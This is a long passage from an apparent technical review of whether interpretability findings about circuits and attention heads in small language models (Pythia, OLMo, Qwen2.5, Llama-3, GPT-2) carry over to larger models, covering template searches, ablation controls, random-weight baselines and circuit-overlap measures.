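number of quanta learned, n ≈ N ÷ C

error above its minimum ∝ 1 ÷ n^α

Each new quantum removes a little error all at once, and the average over very many of them looks like a smooth curve. In the first six Pythia models, the measured α was about 0.083.

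As in Huang and colleagues' setting, a larger network keeps what a smaller one has learned and adds rarer quanta. Suppose a small model has learned 1,000 quanta and a larger one, with 17.5 times as many parameters, has learned 17,500. Coverage is then below 6%, but with α at 0.083, the shared 1,000 account for about 80% of the occasions on which the larger model uses one of its quanta. Research on small models could therefore explain most of a large model's routine work even if it missed most of the model's mechanisms.

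Taken strictly, the theory implies that every quantum in the small model also exists in the large one. The persistence rate would then be 100% for simple and complex mechanisms alike, so choosing simple ones couldn't inflate it and would distort only people's impression of coverage. The choice can bias the persistence rate only if the order of learning varies somewhat between models, so that the most frequent quanta appear in all of them while those near the limit of the small model's capacity may not.

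Michaud and colleagues found some sign of this in an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, and they suggest that a network's random starting point may influence which subtasks it learns.

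Their evidence from real language models is more limited. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by how the model's error on each token depended on its weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. But they did this only for that model, so the result can't show whether a larger model handles the same tokens in the same way. They acknowledge that scaling might totally change what networks learn, and they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption.

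*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports one part of the model by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, but qualifies another by suggesting that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. A small network could then contain a partly learned version of a mechanism, and whether that counts as the same mechanism would depend on the threshold used.

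Tigges and colleagues present their results as evidence for the quantization model, because networks of different sizes learned the same tasks at similar times. Using the quantization model to support those results would therefore be circular, particularly because it assumes that computations recur across scales.

Better support comes from outside Pythia. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks between models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, and translation and multistep arithmetic much later.

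This fits the idea that every model learns certain things early. However, Liu and colleagues measured abilities, not mechanisms, and two models can acquire the same ability by different routes. The correlations dropped substantially when they defined success relative to each model's own best performance. Their selection of tasks and models was not neutral either, because they kept the tasks simple enough for models of about a billion parameters to solve eventually and excluded Pythia models below 410 million parameters for poor performance.

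### Evidence that would decide between the criticism and the reply

Frequency and simplicity usually go together, so the most informative mechanisms are those that are common but hard to describe, or simple but rare. If frequency explains persistence, the common ones should persist and the rare ones should do so less reliably. If the published successes mostly reflect what researchers can recognise, simple mechanisms will seem to persist and complex ones will seem to disappear, regardless of how common they are.

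Researchers can vary the two separately by adding artificial tasks to the training data. Huang and colleagues added such tasks at controlled frequencies, but mainly recorded which models learned them. The next step would be to find each task's mechanism in a small model and then look for it in a larger one.

An easier test would use existing models. A researcher could list the tasks that a small model has learned, separate those it mastered early from those it can barely do by the end of training, and compare how often the mechanisms for each group persist in larger models. A clear drop for the second group would support the looser version of the quantization model. No drop would suggest that choosing simple tasks does little to bias estimates of persistence. If even the simple mechanisms fail a strict test in larger models, the reply is wrong about the individual findings as well as the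 average.

### Several sizes of one family are not several independent tests

Tigges and colleagues used a single model family, and they acknowledge that their data can't establish whether the results hold outside it. The models' shared training data and design help to isolate the effect of size, but a quirk of either is likely to show up at every size. Agreement between five sizes is therefore much weaker evidence about language models in general than agreement between five unrelated models.

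Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n results come from one cluster and any two of them have correlation ρ, they carry as much information about the wider population as this many independent results:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With five sizes and an assumed ρ of 0.8, the effective sample size is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more sizes from the same family could never raise it above 1.25, but adding five sizes from a second, unrelated family would double it.

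The real value of ρ depends on what researchers measure. Model family seems to hardly matter for the order in which models acquire abilities. In Liu and colleagues' data, the six pairs within Pythia have an average correlation of about 0.81, the same as the average across all 45 pairs. However, family may matter a great deal for the internal layout of circuits.

*Architecture, Not Scale* compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share the same keys and values, the vectors that determine where a head attends and what it copies from there. The table shows how many ablations caused 80% damage in each model, from smallest to largest.

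| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall, shared facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference between families is much larger and more consistent than any trend with size. The paper attributes this difference to attention design. It says that when many heads share one set of keys and values, damage to that set affects them all, and that most frontier models in use have this or a similar design. If so, a circuit that persists across the Pythia models may be laid out quite differently in the models people most want to understand.

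The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and the paper worded the factual recall questions differently for each. It tested six models but only one family for each attention design. According to the paper, training matched models with and without shared keys and values would settle the matter.

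The unit of counting is also a problem. If each ablation in Qwen2.5 removed a whole shared group of heads, then six ablations in the 7-billion-parameter model affected up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and the Qwen2.5 induction circuit would not be the more concentrated of the two. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both indirect object identification and factual recall was in the first attention layer, where damage might harm almost anything the model does. The control for indirect object identification doesn't rule this out, because it was a random head from a middle layer.

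The counts in the Pythia column, which go from 5 to 2 to 3, also seem to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that circuits for indirect object identification grow with model size (correlation 0.72). But Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to preserve 80% of performance, while the Pythia column gives the number of heads whose removal destroys 80% of it. A circuit with many redundant heads can be large by both measures, but one with a single indispensable head and many minor ones is large by the first and tiny by the second.

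Relying on one model family was easier to justify in 2024. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because no other suite offered checkpoints for so many sizes and training configurations. They left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing. By 2026, Liu and colleagues could use public checkpoints from OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 as well as Pythia.

### A coding sheet

Two readers can fill in the sheet below separately for the same paper and then compare answers. The third row is the most useful for judging a set of papers, because counting each mechanism once across the set shows how many have been tested for transfer. Neither study in the example had a sampling frame, the full list from which a study draws its tasks, so nobody can calculate how representative their tasks are.

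| Item | What to record | Tigges and colleagues | *Architecture, Not Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Random draw from a full list, earlier papers, or not stated | Earlier papers | Earlier papers, with a new set of facts |
| Reason for choosing them | The paper's own words, shortened | Simple, feasible for small models, already studied | Well established in the literature |
| Tasks and mechanisms | Number of tasks; number of mechanisms compared step by step across sizes | 4 tasks, 1 mechanism | 3 tasks, 0 mechanisms (it compares concentration) |
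| Effect of size on performance | Whether larger models do the task better | Hardly, above 70M | Pythia-6.9B gets about four times as many facts right as Pythia-160M |
| Models left out | Which ones, and why | 70M (fails the main task); 6.9B and 12B (cost) | None mentioned |
| Inputs, components or checkpoints left out | The rule for exclusion | Name-mover candidates scoring 10% or less; checkpoints before the circuit forms | Facts that a model gets wrong |
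| Range of sizes | Largest model divided by smallest, counting only models whose internals the study examined for the main result | 17.5 | 43 in Pythia, 14 in Qwen2.5 |
| Families | How many, and what differs between them besides size | 1 | 2, with different attention design, data, tokenizer and training recipe |

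## Checking how the large model was searched

After choosing a mechanism and a larger model, researchers can search the larger model for heads that resemble those they found in the small model, or they can first work out how the larger model performs the task and then compare the result with the small model. The two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the mechanism persists in the same larger model.

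### Template search and fresh discovery

A template search turns a known mechanism into a score. For name-mover heads, it might run as follows:

1. Describe what the heads do in the small model: at the end of the sentence, they attend to the name that occurs only once.
2. Turn the description into a number that a program can calculate for any head, such as the attention on that name divided by the attention on the other one.
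3. Score every head in the larger model, and keep those above a threshold or the five with the highest scores.
4. Ablate those heads, and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads.
5. Report a successful transfer if the damage is clearly greater.

Fresh discovery starts from the larger model's output:

1. Measure how much each component affects the answer, whatever it attends to.
2. Find the earlier components that feed the important ones, and repeat.
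3. Work out what each component does, from its attention pattern and from experiments with altered inputs.
4. Check how much of the model's performance the whole set accounts for.
5. Compare the set with the small model's mechanism.

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-2 small from scratch, which led them to the heads that lower the correct name's logit. A template based on their three-step procedure would not have included those heads.

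In fresh discovery, researchers try to explain the model's whole answer, so they can see what the known head types leave unexplained. A template search doesn't measure that remainder, so it can show that the heads it found matter, but not that they matter most.

Searching for a circuit afresh in the large model also involves choices. Researchers usually average over many prompts, which *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. The attribution method matters too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks had much more in common under one method than under another.

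### When the heads persist but something else does the work

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, asked what lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The two candidates were induction heads and function-vector heads. The outputs of function-vector heads summarize the task the examples share, such as giving the opposite of a word.

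They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found induction heads with the usual test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, inserted a head's average output from examples with correct answers, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. Then they ablated the top-scoring heads of each type.

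Induction scores were about the same at every model size, so someone using a template search would have concluded that induction heads persist. But induction scores are correlated with function-vector scores, and some heads rank high on both. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as they did from random ablations. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. The gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

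Induction heads still mattered in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning differently, by comparing a model's error on the 50th token of a text with its error on the 500th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The heads therefore persist and keep some of their effect on long texts, but their share of few-shot learning falls. Yin and Steinhardt also relied on templates, and they compared only two types of head, so a third type could account for part of the few-shot learning.

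### Several templates, thresholds and measures

Each extra attempt raises the chance of a false match, as in the earlier example of three tries. Four head types, three thresholds and two measures of damage make 24 possible combinations. If each had a 5% chance of a false match and all were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 71%. Real combinations overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

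Selecting heads by rank makes it even easier to get a hit. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of heads in each layer by a copying score, and Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% in the whole model. This kind of rule returns heads from any network, even one that lacks the mechanism. Both papers then ablate the selected heads and compare them with random ones, and a search of this kind can fail only at that step.

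Further attempts can also find real mechanisms that a crude search would miss. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) made three attempts to locate the induction heads of Pythia-410M. The test was to complete a repeated pair of random tokens, which the intact model did correctly 3.7% of the time. Ablating six heads that ranked high on a general measure of specialised activity reduced accuracy to 2.1%, and ablating a better-targeted set reduced it to 0.85%. Finally, Xu ablated all 11 heads that attended to the right place at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would, and accuracy fell to zero.

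The first attempt alone would have made induction look much less dependent on a small group of heads. However, Xu adopted the threshold of 50 because it brought accuracy to zero in this model, so the zero accuracy is not independent evidence. Xu then applied the same threshold to three other models, and those results are more convincing.

When a researcher reports the best of four templates, the fair comparison is with the most damaging of four random sets of heads, not with the average random set.

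### One task, three models, three main head types

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried several templates on each of three models and reported the ones that failed as well. Each model uses about a billion parameters for any one token:

- Pythia 1B, trained on a text collection called the Pile;
- OLMo 1B, trained on a different collection, DCLM;
- OLMoE 1B-7B, also trained on DCLM, which has 7 billion parameters in total but sends each token through only 8 of 64 "expert" subnetworks.

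The four tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, successor sequences (continuing a list of days, months, ordinals or numbers) and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live, then has to complete a sentence about one of them with the right city.

For each task, Xu selected candidate heads by where they attended, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the change in accuracy, meaning the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was correct. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. One set would not have been enough, because in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* Xu found that removing one random set from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy on repeated pairs from 4% to 36%, while eight other sets gave an average of 8%.

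The table shows the results for indirect object identification. Changes are in percentage points, and brackets give the mean and standard deviation for the ten random sets where Xu reports them.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
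| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in at least 99.6% of prompts. But the most damaging ablation removed previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-mover heads in OLMoE. Trying four templates is unlikely to explain this much damage. In OLMo, for example, the most damaging of four random sets would cause a drop of about 16 points on average if the effects were normally distributed, while removing the S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 32.

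OLMoE's accuracy is low because its top prediction was often a word other than a name, so accuracy is a poor measure of how it chooses between the names. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A paper that reported only accuracy would have concluded that these heads failed to transfer.

### Pythia's name-mover heads

Pythia's name-movers are the clearest case of a misleading match to the template. Its best candidate fit the template most closely of the three models, attending to the right name about 20 times as much as to the other, compared with about 4 times for the best in OLMo and 8 times in OLMoE. But removing Pythia's top five candidates raised accuracy from 90% to about 97%, roughly one standard deviation above the average for removing random heads. Xu concludes that these heads reflect an answer that earlier layers have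 already computed, and do not cause it.

That conclusion may be too strong. When Xu removed the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference dropped from 4.00 to −0.47, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The accuracy losses from removing each group separately add up to only 26 points, so the name-movers evidently do contribute once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Similarly, removing the three name-movers in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%. By the standard Xu applies to Pythia, these original name-movers might not have counted as a cause either.

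The template is also looser than the original definition, because Xu's score measures only where a head attends, whereas Wang and colleagues also checked that the head copies the name. The score therefore can't distinguish name-movers from heads that attend to the right name but make the model less likely to output it, as two heads in GPT-2 small do. If Pythia's five candidates include both kinds, their effects could partly cancel out.

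These doubts also help to reconcile Xu with Tigges and colleagues, who reported that known head types account for over 70% of the last step of the task across several sizes of Pythia. They measured how much those heads contribute directly to the logits in the intact model. Xu measured how much worse the model does without them, which may be only slightly worse even if they contribute most of the answer, because other heads can compensate.

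The large effect of removing Pythia's previous-token heads also needs cautious interpretation. Xu removed eight of them, against five for the name-mover and S-inhibition sets, and does not report ten random draws for that comparison. Accuracy on greater-than was unchanged, so the ablation doesn't disable the model generally. But it eliminated induction in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which suggests that several later mechanisms use these heads' output. Ablation tends to make components early in a chain look more important, because removing them also disrupts everything downstream. Previous-token heads are also part of the circuit in GPT-2 small, so their large effect in Pythia doesn't by itself imply a different algorithm.

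### The other tasks, and how much the models disagree

Xu summarises the study as a grid of 12 task-model cells and concludes that no two cells share the same main head type at a comparable effect size. The table gives each cell's main head type and change in accuracy.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
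| Greater-than | Attends to the starting year, −69 | Attends to the starting year, −1 (logit difference −2.0) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor sequences | Attends to the current item, −38; previous-token, −28 | Attends to the current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Attends to the right city, −16 after a correction | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

The conclusion depends heavily on effect size. Previous-token heads are the main type in five of the 12 cells, and for variable binding their effects in OLMo and OLMoE are only 6 points apart. Someone interested in transfer would compare models on the same task and might ignore effect size. In three of the 12 such comparisons, the two models share a main type: Pythia and OLMo on greater-than and on successor sequences, and OLMo and OLMoE on variable binding.

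Even that count depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy on the greater-than task slightly more than removing the heads that attend to the starting year (6.0 points against 4.6), but it reduced the logit difference slightly less (2.21 against 2.33). If this one result were ranked by logit difference instead, all three models would agree on greater-than, and the count would rise from three to five.

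Two of the cells show how a template can pick the wrong heads. In Pythia, the top candidate for a successor head put 7% of its attention on the current item and 91% on the token before it. It was the model's strongest previous-token head, and it came first only because the rule had to rank some head first. Xu's template again tests only attention, while Gould and colleagues required a successor head to promote the next item in the series. Xu's result therefore doesn't show that Pythia lacks successor heads.

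For variable binding, removing Pythia's top five candidate heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is. After Xu excluded such heads, the next five candidates did support the task, and removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in the other two models, where the replacement heads had no effect on the task or slightly harmed it. If Xu had studied only Pythia, the correction would have looked like a general improvement to the method.

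Finally, the labels overlap. Xu's two papers list the individual heads, and all three of OLMo's induction heads are also among its five candidates for greater-than. Two models can therefore differ in "main head type" partly because of which label each head was given.

### What Xu's comparison can and can't establish about scale

The three models differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer but have nearly the same active size. The study is therefore strong evidence that a circuit from one model may not fit another, but it isn't evidence that greater size is the reason. It still helps judge transfer across scale, because it suggests how much models can differ at roughly the same size.

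Each model also comes from a single training run. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the seed, and selected the heads that seemed to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. These heads were in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. Nobody has yet repeated the billion-parameter runs to see whether the main head type also varies with the seed.

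Xu claims that GPT-2 small can't do indirect object identification, reporting that it preferred the right name in only 57% of prompts. The original study, by Wang and colleagues, found 99.3% over 100,000 sentences. The two papers probably tested different models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a re-creation trained with the public nanoGPT code on a newer dataset, FineWeb, so it has the same architecture as OpenAI's model but different weights. Both OpenAI's model and Pythia-160M, which Tigges and colleagues found to perform well, contradict Xu's suggestion that models first solve the task reliably at about a billion parameters.

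Xu recommends working out the circuit again for each new model by trying a full set of templates. This is better than trying one template, but it can only identify head types that somebody has already described.

### Starting from the large model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of fresh discovery in a large model. It studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 26%, about as good as guessing, so there was no small-model circuit to use as a template.

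They calculated how much each head and MLP contributed directly to the logit of the correct letter, averaged over 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla did well. 45 components, 32 of them heads, made up 80% of the positive contributions. As a check, they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, which recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

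Lieberum and colleagues then found that the important heads, called "correct-letter" heads, attended to the answer letters themselves. This ruled out a mechanism like induction that had seemed plausible, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its answer and later attends to the text of the right one. The correct-letter heads received information from earlier heads that had attended to the text of the right answer. A search with an induction template could have found induction heads in Chinchilla without revealing any of this.

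Lieberum and colleagues were more successful at locating the components than at understanding them. They could compress the information that steers the correct-letter heads into three dimensions, which seemed to encode an item's place in a list, without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so the heads must also use something specific to the usual letters. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects.

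Nanda, a co-author, wrote in an informal summary that the standard techniques "basically continued to work" in a model of this size, but called the project a "many month manual slog". The amount of manual work helps explain why researchers so often use templates instead. Nanda also guessed that mechanisms are messy at every scale, and felt more optimistic about studying small models as a result.

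The Chinchilla study is evidence about coverage rather than persistence. The large model could answer multiple-choice questions and the smaller one could not, so research on the smaller model could not have revealed the mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the ability appears only at scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If they are right, the result fits the theory that larger networks add rarer skills.

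### Predicting the large circuit from the small one

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to learn which components of a larger model correspond to the important ones in a smaller model. Their method avoids human templates and does not analyse the large model from scratch.

Let s be a list of importance scores for the small model's heads and MLPs on one task. Let W be a grid of weights that links every component of the small model to every component of the large one. Then:

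predicted scores = s × W

m = sigmoid(predicted scores), a value between 0 and 1 for each large-model component

output used = m × output on the normal prompt + (1 − m) × output on an altered prompt

Training adjusts W so that the large model, running on these mixed outputs, gives nearly the same answers as usual. A penalty on m keeps the method from preserving everything. Once trained on some tasks, W can turn the small model's scores for a new task into a predicted circuit for the large model.

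To grade a prediction, Shao and colleagues kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the outputs of the rest with altered ones, and measured how much of the normal performance remained. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and took the area under the curve of recovered performance against circuit size. Full recovery at every size would score 1, and an untrained W scored 0.25.

The best results came from predicting circuits in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from those in the 1-billion-parameter one. On tasks left out of training, the six predictions averaged 0.44. Attribution applied directly to the larger model averaged 0.38, but it is a weak baseline here, scoring only 0.25 to 0.28 on indirect object identification, addition and subtraction. Some of the left-out tasks were also similar to training tasks. For example, when addition was the test, the training data included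 subtraction.

The controls are more persuasive. If W had only learned which components of the larger model tend to matter, shuffling the small model's scores would make no difference. When Shao and colleagues shuffled them, the average fell to 0.30, so about three-quarters of the gain over the untrained W depended on the scores being assigned to the right small-model components. The exception was an easy set of science questions, where shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones. Matching layers by relative depth alone did no better than an untrained W.

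Results were weaker for other pairs. The table covers a simple multiple-choice task and uses whichever of three ways of training W worked best. Shao and colleagues divided the predicted score by the direct score, which gives 28% to 33% for the Qwen2.5 pairs. This ratio overstates how well the method works, because an untrained W already scores about a quarter. The last column therefore subtracts this baseline from both scores before dividing.

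| Small → large model | Predicted circuit | Direct attribution | Share of the gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

In Llama-3, the predictions hardly got worse as the target model grew. The share fell mainly because direct attribution worked much better on the 8-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5, the predictions were poor, even for models close in size.

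The method also failed on indirect object identification, the best-studied circuit. In GPT-2 medium, direct attribution scored 1.42, but predictions from GPT-2 small scored 0.25 when W was trained on other tasks and 0.22 when it was trained on the same one. This failure doesn't show that the circuit is absent from GPT-2 medium. For a single task, some choice of W could produce any ranking of the larger model's components, including the right one, so training must have failed to find such a W.

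Low scores from this method are therefore weak evidence about whether mechanisms persist. The high scores support partial continuity, at least between the two smaller Llama-3 models, because knowing which components matter in one helps to predict which matter in the other. But W links components by importance, not function, and can link an attention head to an MLP, so a link doesn't establish that the components perform the same computation.

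### Questions to ask of a transfer test

- **Where did the search start?** If it started from known head types, a success shows that they are present, and the main mechanism may be something else.
- **What share of the larger model's performance do the matched components explain?** Without a figure, nobody can rule out a larger contribution from elsewhere.
- **Does the score test what a component does, or only where it attends?** An attention score alone can match heads with opposite effects.
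- **Could the search have come back empty?** A fixed threshold allows that, but a rule that takes the top five heads doesn't.
- **How many templates, thresholds and measures did the researchers try, and did they settle on them before looking at the larger model?** If they report only the best combination, treat its effect as an overestimate.
- **Does the result hold for both accuracy and logit difference?** Some ablations in OLMo and OLMoE barely changed the first while greatly reducing the second.
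- **Did the researchers remove the candidate groups together as well as separately?** Separate ablations can make each of two redundant groups look unimportant.
- **Which exact weights did they test?** A model's name and size aren't enough, as the two versions of GPT-2 small show.
- **Do models of the same size agree with each other?** If they don't, a mismatch between a small and a large model can't be put down to scale.

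## Testing whether a match is real and whether a miss is an absence

A transfer test can report a mechanism that the larger model lacks, which raises the apparent persistence rate, or overlook one that it has, which lowers the rate. With p again standing for the share of mechanisms present, s for sensitivity and f for the false-match rate, the earlier formula rearranges to:

apparent success rate = f + (s − f) × p

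The true rate affects the result only through the gap between s and f. If a search is as likely to report an absent mechanism as a present one, its success rate provides no evidence about persistence. Researchers therefore need estimates of both error rates at each model size, because either may change as models grow.

### Matches in untrained networks

A simple check for false matches is to run the method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method finds there is a false match.

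*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotional content. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

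In a comparable demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the internal vectors over each sentence, and several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This is probably because a random network's vectors still depend on which words are in the sentence, such as "awful", and the probe can learn how those words relate to sentiment.

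Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and see how often a copy does as well as the trained one:

p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

They tried this with 20 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. This test is demanding because the smallest p-value possible with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers. In a similar test on parts of speech, the middle layers passed.

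Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the claim being tested. When Méloux and colleagues tested whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places, they randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors, which already contain some geographic information. The trained model's final layers still outperformed this baseline, which is evidence that the layers add geographic information beyond what the token vectors contain.

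Probes only detect information, whereas most transfer tests also intervene on the model. But intervening doesn't rule out false matches, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed with indirect object identification. They used a method called causal abstraction:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task.
2. Train a map that translates the model's internal vectors into the algorithm's variables.
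3. Use the map to swap the value of one variable between two sentences.
4. Count how often the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. When Sutter and colleagues allowed complex non-linear maps, the predictions were right 100% of the time in language models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of this kind can be found to fit any algorithm to any network. In a transfer test with no limit on the map, s and f would both be 1, and the apparent persistence rate would be 100% whatever the true rate was.

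Allowing only linear maps avoids this source of false matches, but the search can then miss information that a model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so it helps to report how complex a map had to be as well as how accurate it was.

Comparisons of feature dictionaries need random baselines too. *SAEBench* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The trained model's features did better on most measures that use labelled data, but their automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher, and on one measure the random model's features scored higher. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used trained language models but froze parts of the autoencoders at random values. A "soft-frozen" autoencoder explained only 6% less of the variation in the model's activations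 than a fully trained one. Good scores on such measures in both a small and a large model are therefore weak evidence that the two learned the same features.

### How much overlap to expect

Papers often compare circuits by counting shared components. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

overlap = components in both circuits ÷ components in at least one of them

If two circuits have ten components each and share six, they contain 14 distinct components, so their overlap is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. Overlap ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared components to 1 for identical circuits.

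*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this for six tasks in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two automated attribution methods. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model overlapped by 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when they all came from one method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which Tigges and colleagues also used.

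Most of the shared components are MLP blocks, which plausibly do general processing that any task needs. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. Ablation supports this explanation. For five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the same number and types of other components. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit.

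Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But they varied widely between examples of the same task. The neurons shared by at least half of the examples typically made up about 4% of any one example's circuit, which makes these circuits hard to compare even within one model.

Raw overlap across scale is therefore hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling to compare it with. The lowest reasonable floor is the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share q of the components, this is about q ÷ (2 − q), which is 0.05 for circuits covering a tenth of the model and 0.33 for circuits covering half. A better floor is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. The ceiling is the overlap between repeated extractions of the same circuit from the same model.

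Suppose the indirect object circuits of a small and a large model overlap by 0.50. If the small model's indirect object circuit also overlaps by 0.45 with the large model's addition circuit, the 0.50 is hardly evidence of a shared mechanism. If the overlap with the addition circuit is only 0.10, and two extractions of the large model's indirect object circuit overlap by just 0.55, then 0.50 is close to the best possible result.

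Researchers comparing models of different sizes also have to decide which components correspond. If they choose the pairing that gives the most overlap, they should do the same for the unrelated task, or the floor will be too low.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the same copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The task varied only in how common the words were in Pythia's training data. There were four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three extractions for each in each model.

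They pruned connections one at a time, discarding those whose removal hardly changed the output. To test whether the resulting circuits differed in function, they started with the core of connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. In the last column below, 100% would mean that the added connections helped equally in every condition.

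| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
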